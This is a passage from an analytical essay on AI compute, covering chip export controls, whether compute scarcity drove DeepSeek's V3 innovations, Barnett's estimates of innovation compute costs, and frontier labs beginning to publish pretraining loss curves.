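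By Bogaart and colleagues' count, about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States. Some chips reach China despite American export limits. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth through Malaysia. That sum would buy tens of thousands of advanced chips, many times the 2,048 that DeepSeek used for V3, but it is small next to Meta's budget for one year. Stewart also reports that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain.

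### Whether scarce chips lead to better methods

If a shortage of chips pushed DeepSeek to find its methods, the leaders' larger budgets might be less of an advantage than they look. In Barnett's data, the best on this question, half of the 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and V3 needed no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A team with only eight H100 chips could also have developed about half of them. Nine needed almost no computation, since they perform the same mathematics faster and a short trial is enough to test them.

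The Transformer, the most important of these, was also among those that took the least compute to develop. Barnett estimates that Google's experiments for it used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/80,000 of V3's pretraining. Epoch AI counts the Transformer as evidence that companies with more compute have an advantage in invention, but concedes in a note that such ideas may not have needed much compute. On this evidence, Google's advantage in 2017 was more likely its researchers than its chips. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of better algorithms in rival countries.

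DeepSeek's own inventions tell a different story.

| Innovation in V3 | Developer | Compute for experiments (FLOP) | Share of V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing experts with a bias | DeepSeek | 2.8 × 10^21 | 0.1% |
| Fine-grained and shared experts | DeepSeek | 1.2 × 10^23 | 4% |
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek | 1.6 × 10^23 | 5% |
| V3's version of multi-token prediction | DeepSeek | 1.7 × 10^23 | 5% |
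| Original multi-token prediction | Meta | 3.9 × 10^23 | 12% |

Eight H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would need 14 to 21 months for any one of DeepSeek's three expensive innovations. A cluster the size of V3's, also running at 40%, would need less than three days. DeepSeek had few chips compared with OpenAI, but enough to test ideas that a university group could not. It may have benefited from having enough compute for large experiments but too little to waste on an inefficient model.

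Developing these methods probably took more compute than these figures show. Barnett counted only the experiments that appeared in the published papers, leaving out failed ideas and much of the later work to check that a method still helps in a larger model. The sample also excludes anything that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic invented and kept secret. However, researchers with less compute would have run smaller tests and stopped the unpromising ones sooner. Barnett allows that scarcity might also lead them to look for different methods that suit small budgets.

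More compute also helps researchers test methods once they have thought of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that researchers with more compute can "run more experiments to validate algorithmic ideas". A small team may think of a method as easily as a large one, but it can't test as many candidates at full size. The amount of compute needed for this testing is growing. If the growth in Barnett's data continues, a typical innovation that needs a measurable amount of computation will take 10^24 FLOP in 2028, almost a third of V3's pretraining.

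DeepSeek treats its shortage of compute as a handicap. Its chief executive called computing power the company's main obstacle, and in its report on V3.2 the company said the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. DeepSeek planned to fix this with more pretraining, and factual recall did improve sharply in V4-Pro. This fits the view that scarcity gives a laboratory a strong reason to find savings, but that adding compute still improves its models after it has found them.

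### The comparison that nobody has published

No leading laboratory has published a pair of frontier models trained on the same data, one with DeepSeek's methods and one without. Comparing two such models would directly answer much of the question, but no one is likely to train them.

Cost alone is a good reason not to measure these savings at full scale. To measure directly how much compute a mixture of experts saves at 10^26 FLOP, a developer would have to train a dense model to the same loss. That would take about 18 times as much compute if the trend that Tian and colleagues measured in small models continues that far. At V3's cost per operation, the developer would spend about $3 billion on a model that would be obsolete by the time it was finished. The developer could instead train a dense model with the same 10^26 FLOP, compare the losses and estimate the saving from a scaling law,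 but that would still cost around $160 million. Testing every combination of four methods would take 16 runs, and the combinations matter because the methods' savings overlap.

Comparing finished models from different companies is a poor substitute for a controlled comparison, because the models differ in data, post-training and length of training as well as architecture. V3 was trained on 400 tokens for each active parameter, whereas a well-known rule of thumb for dense models is about 20. Developers often train a small model for longer than is best for the training budget, because a small model is cheaper to run. Such a model uses more training compute than a larger one would need to reach the same loss, so comparing two models' total compute can make either recipe look worse than it is.

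The leading laboratories have become slightly less secretive. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of the company's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and of one unreleased model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan (2026) responded with the same kind of data for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The losses of both companies' models have fallen over time. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it separates improvements in the base model from improvements in post-training.

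But both charts plot loss against time, not compute, so a fall in loss could come from a larger run, a better method or better data. Anthropic has also begun to report how it allocates its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A compute figure for each point on the loss curve would be more useful, because outsiders could then estimate how much more efficient each company's whole recipe had become. They still couldn't tell how much of the gain came from methods that DeepSeek published.
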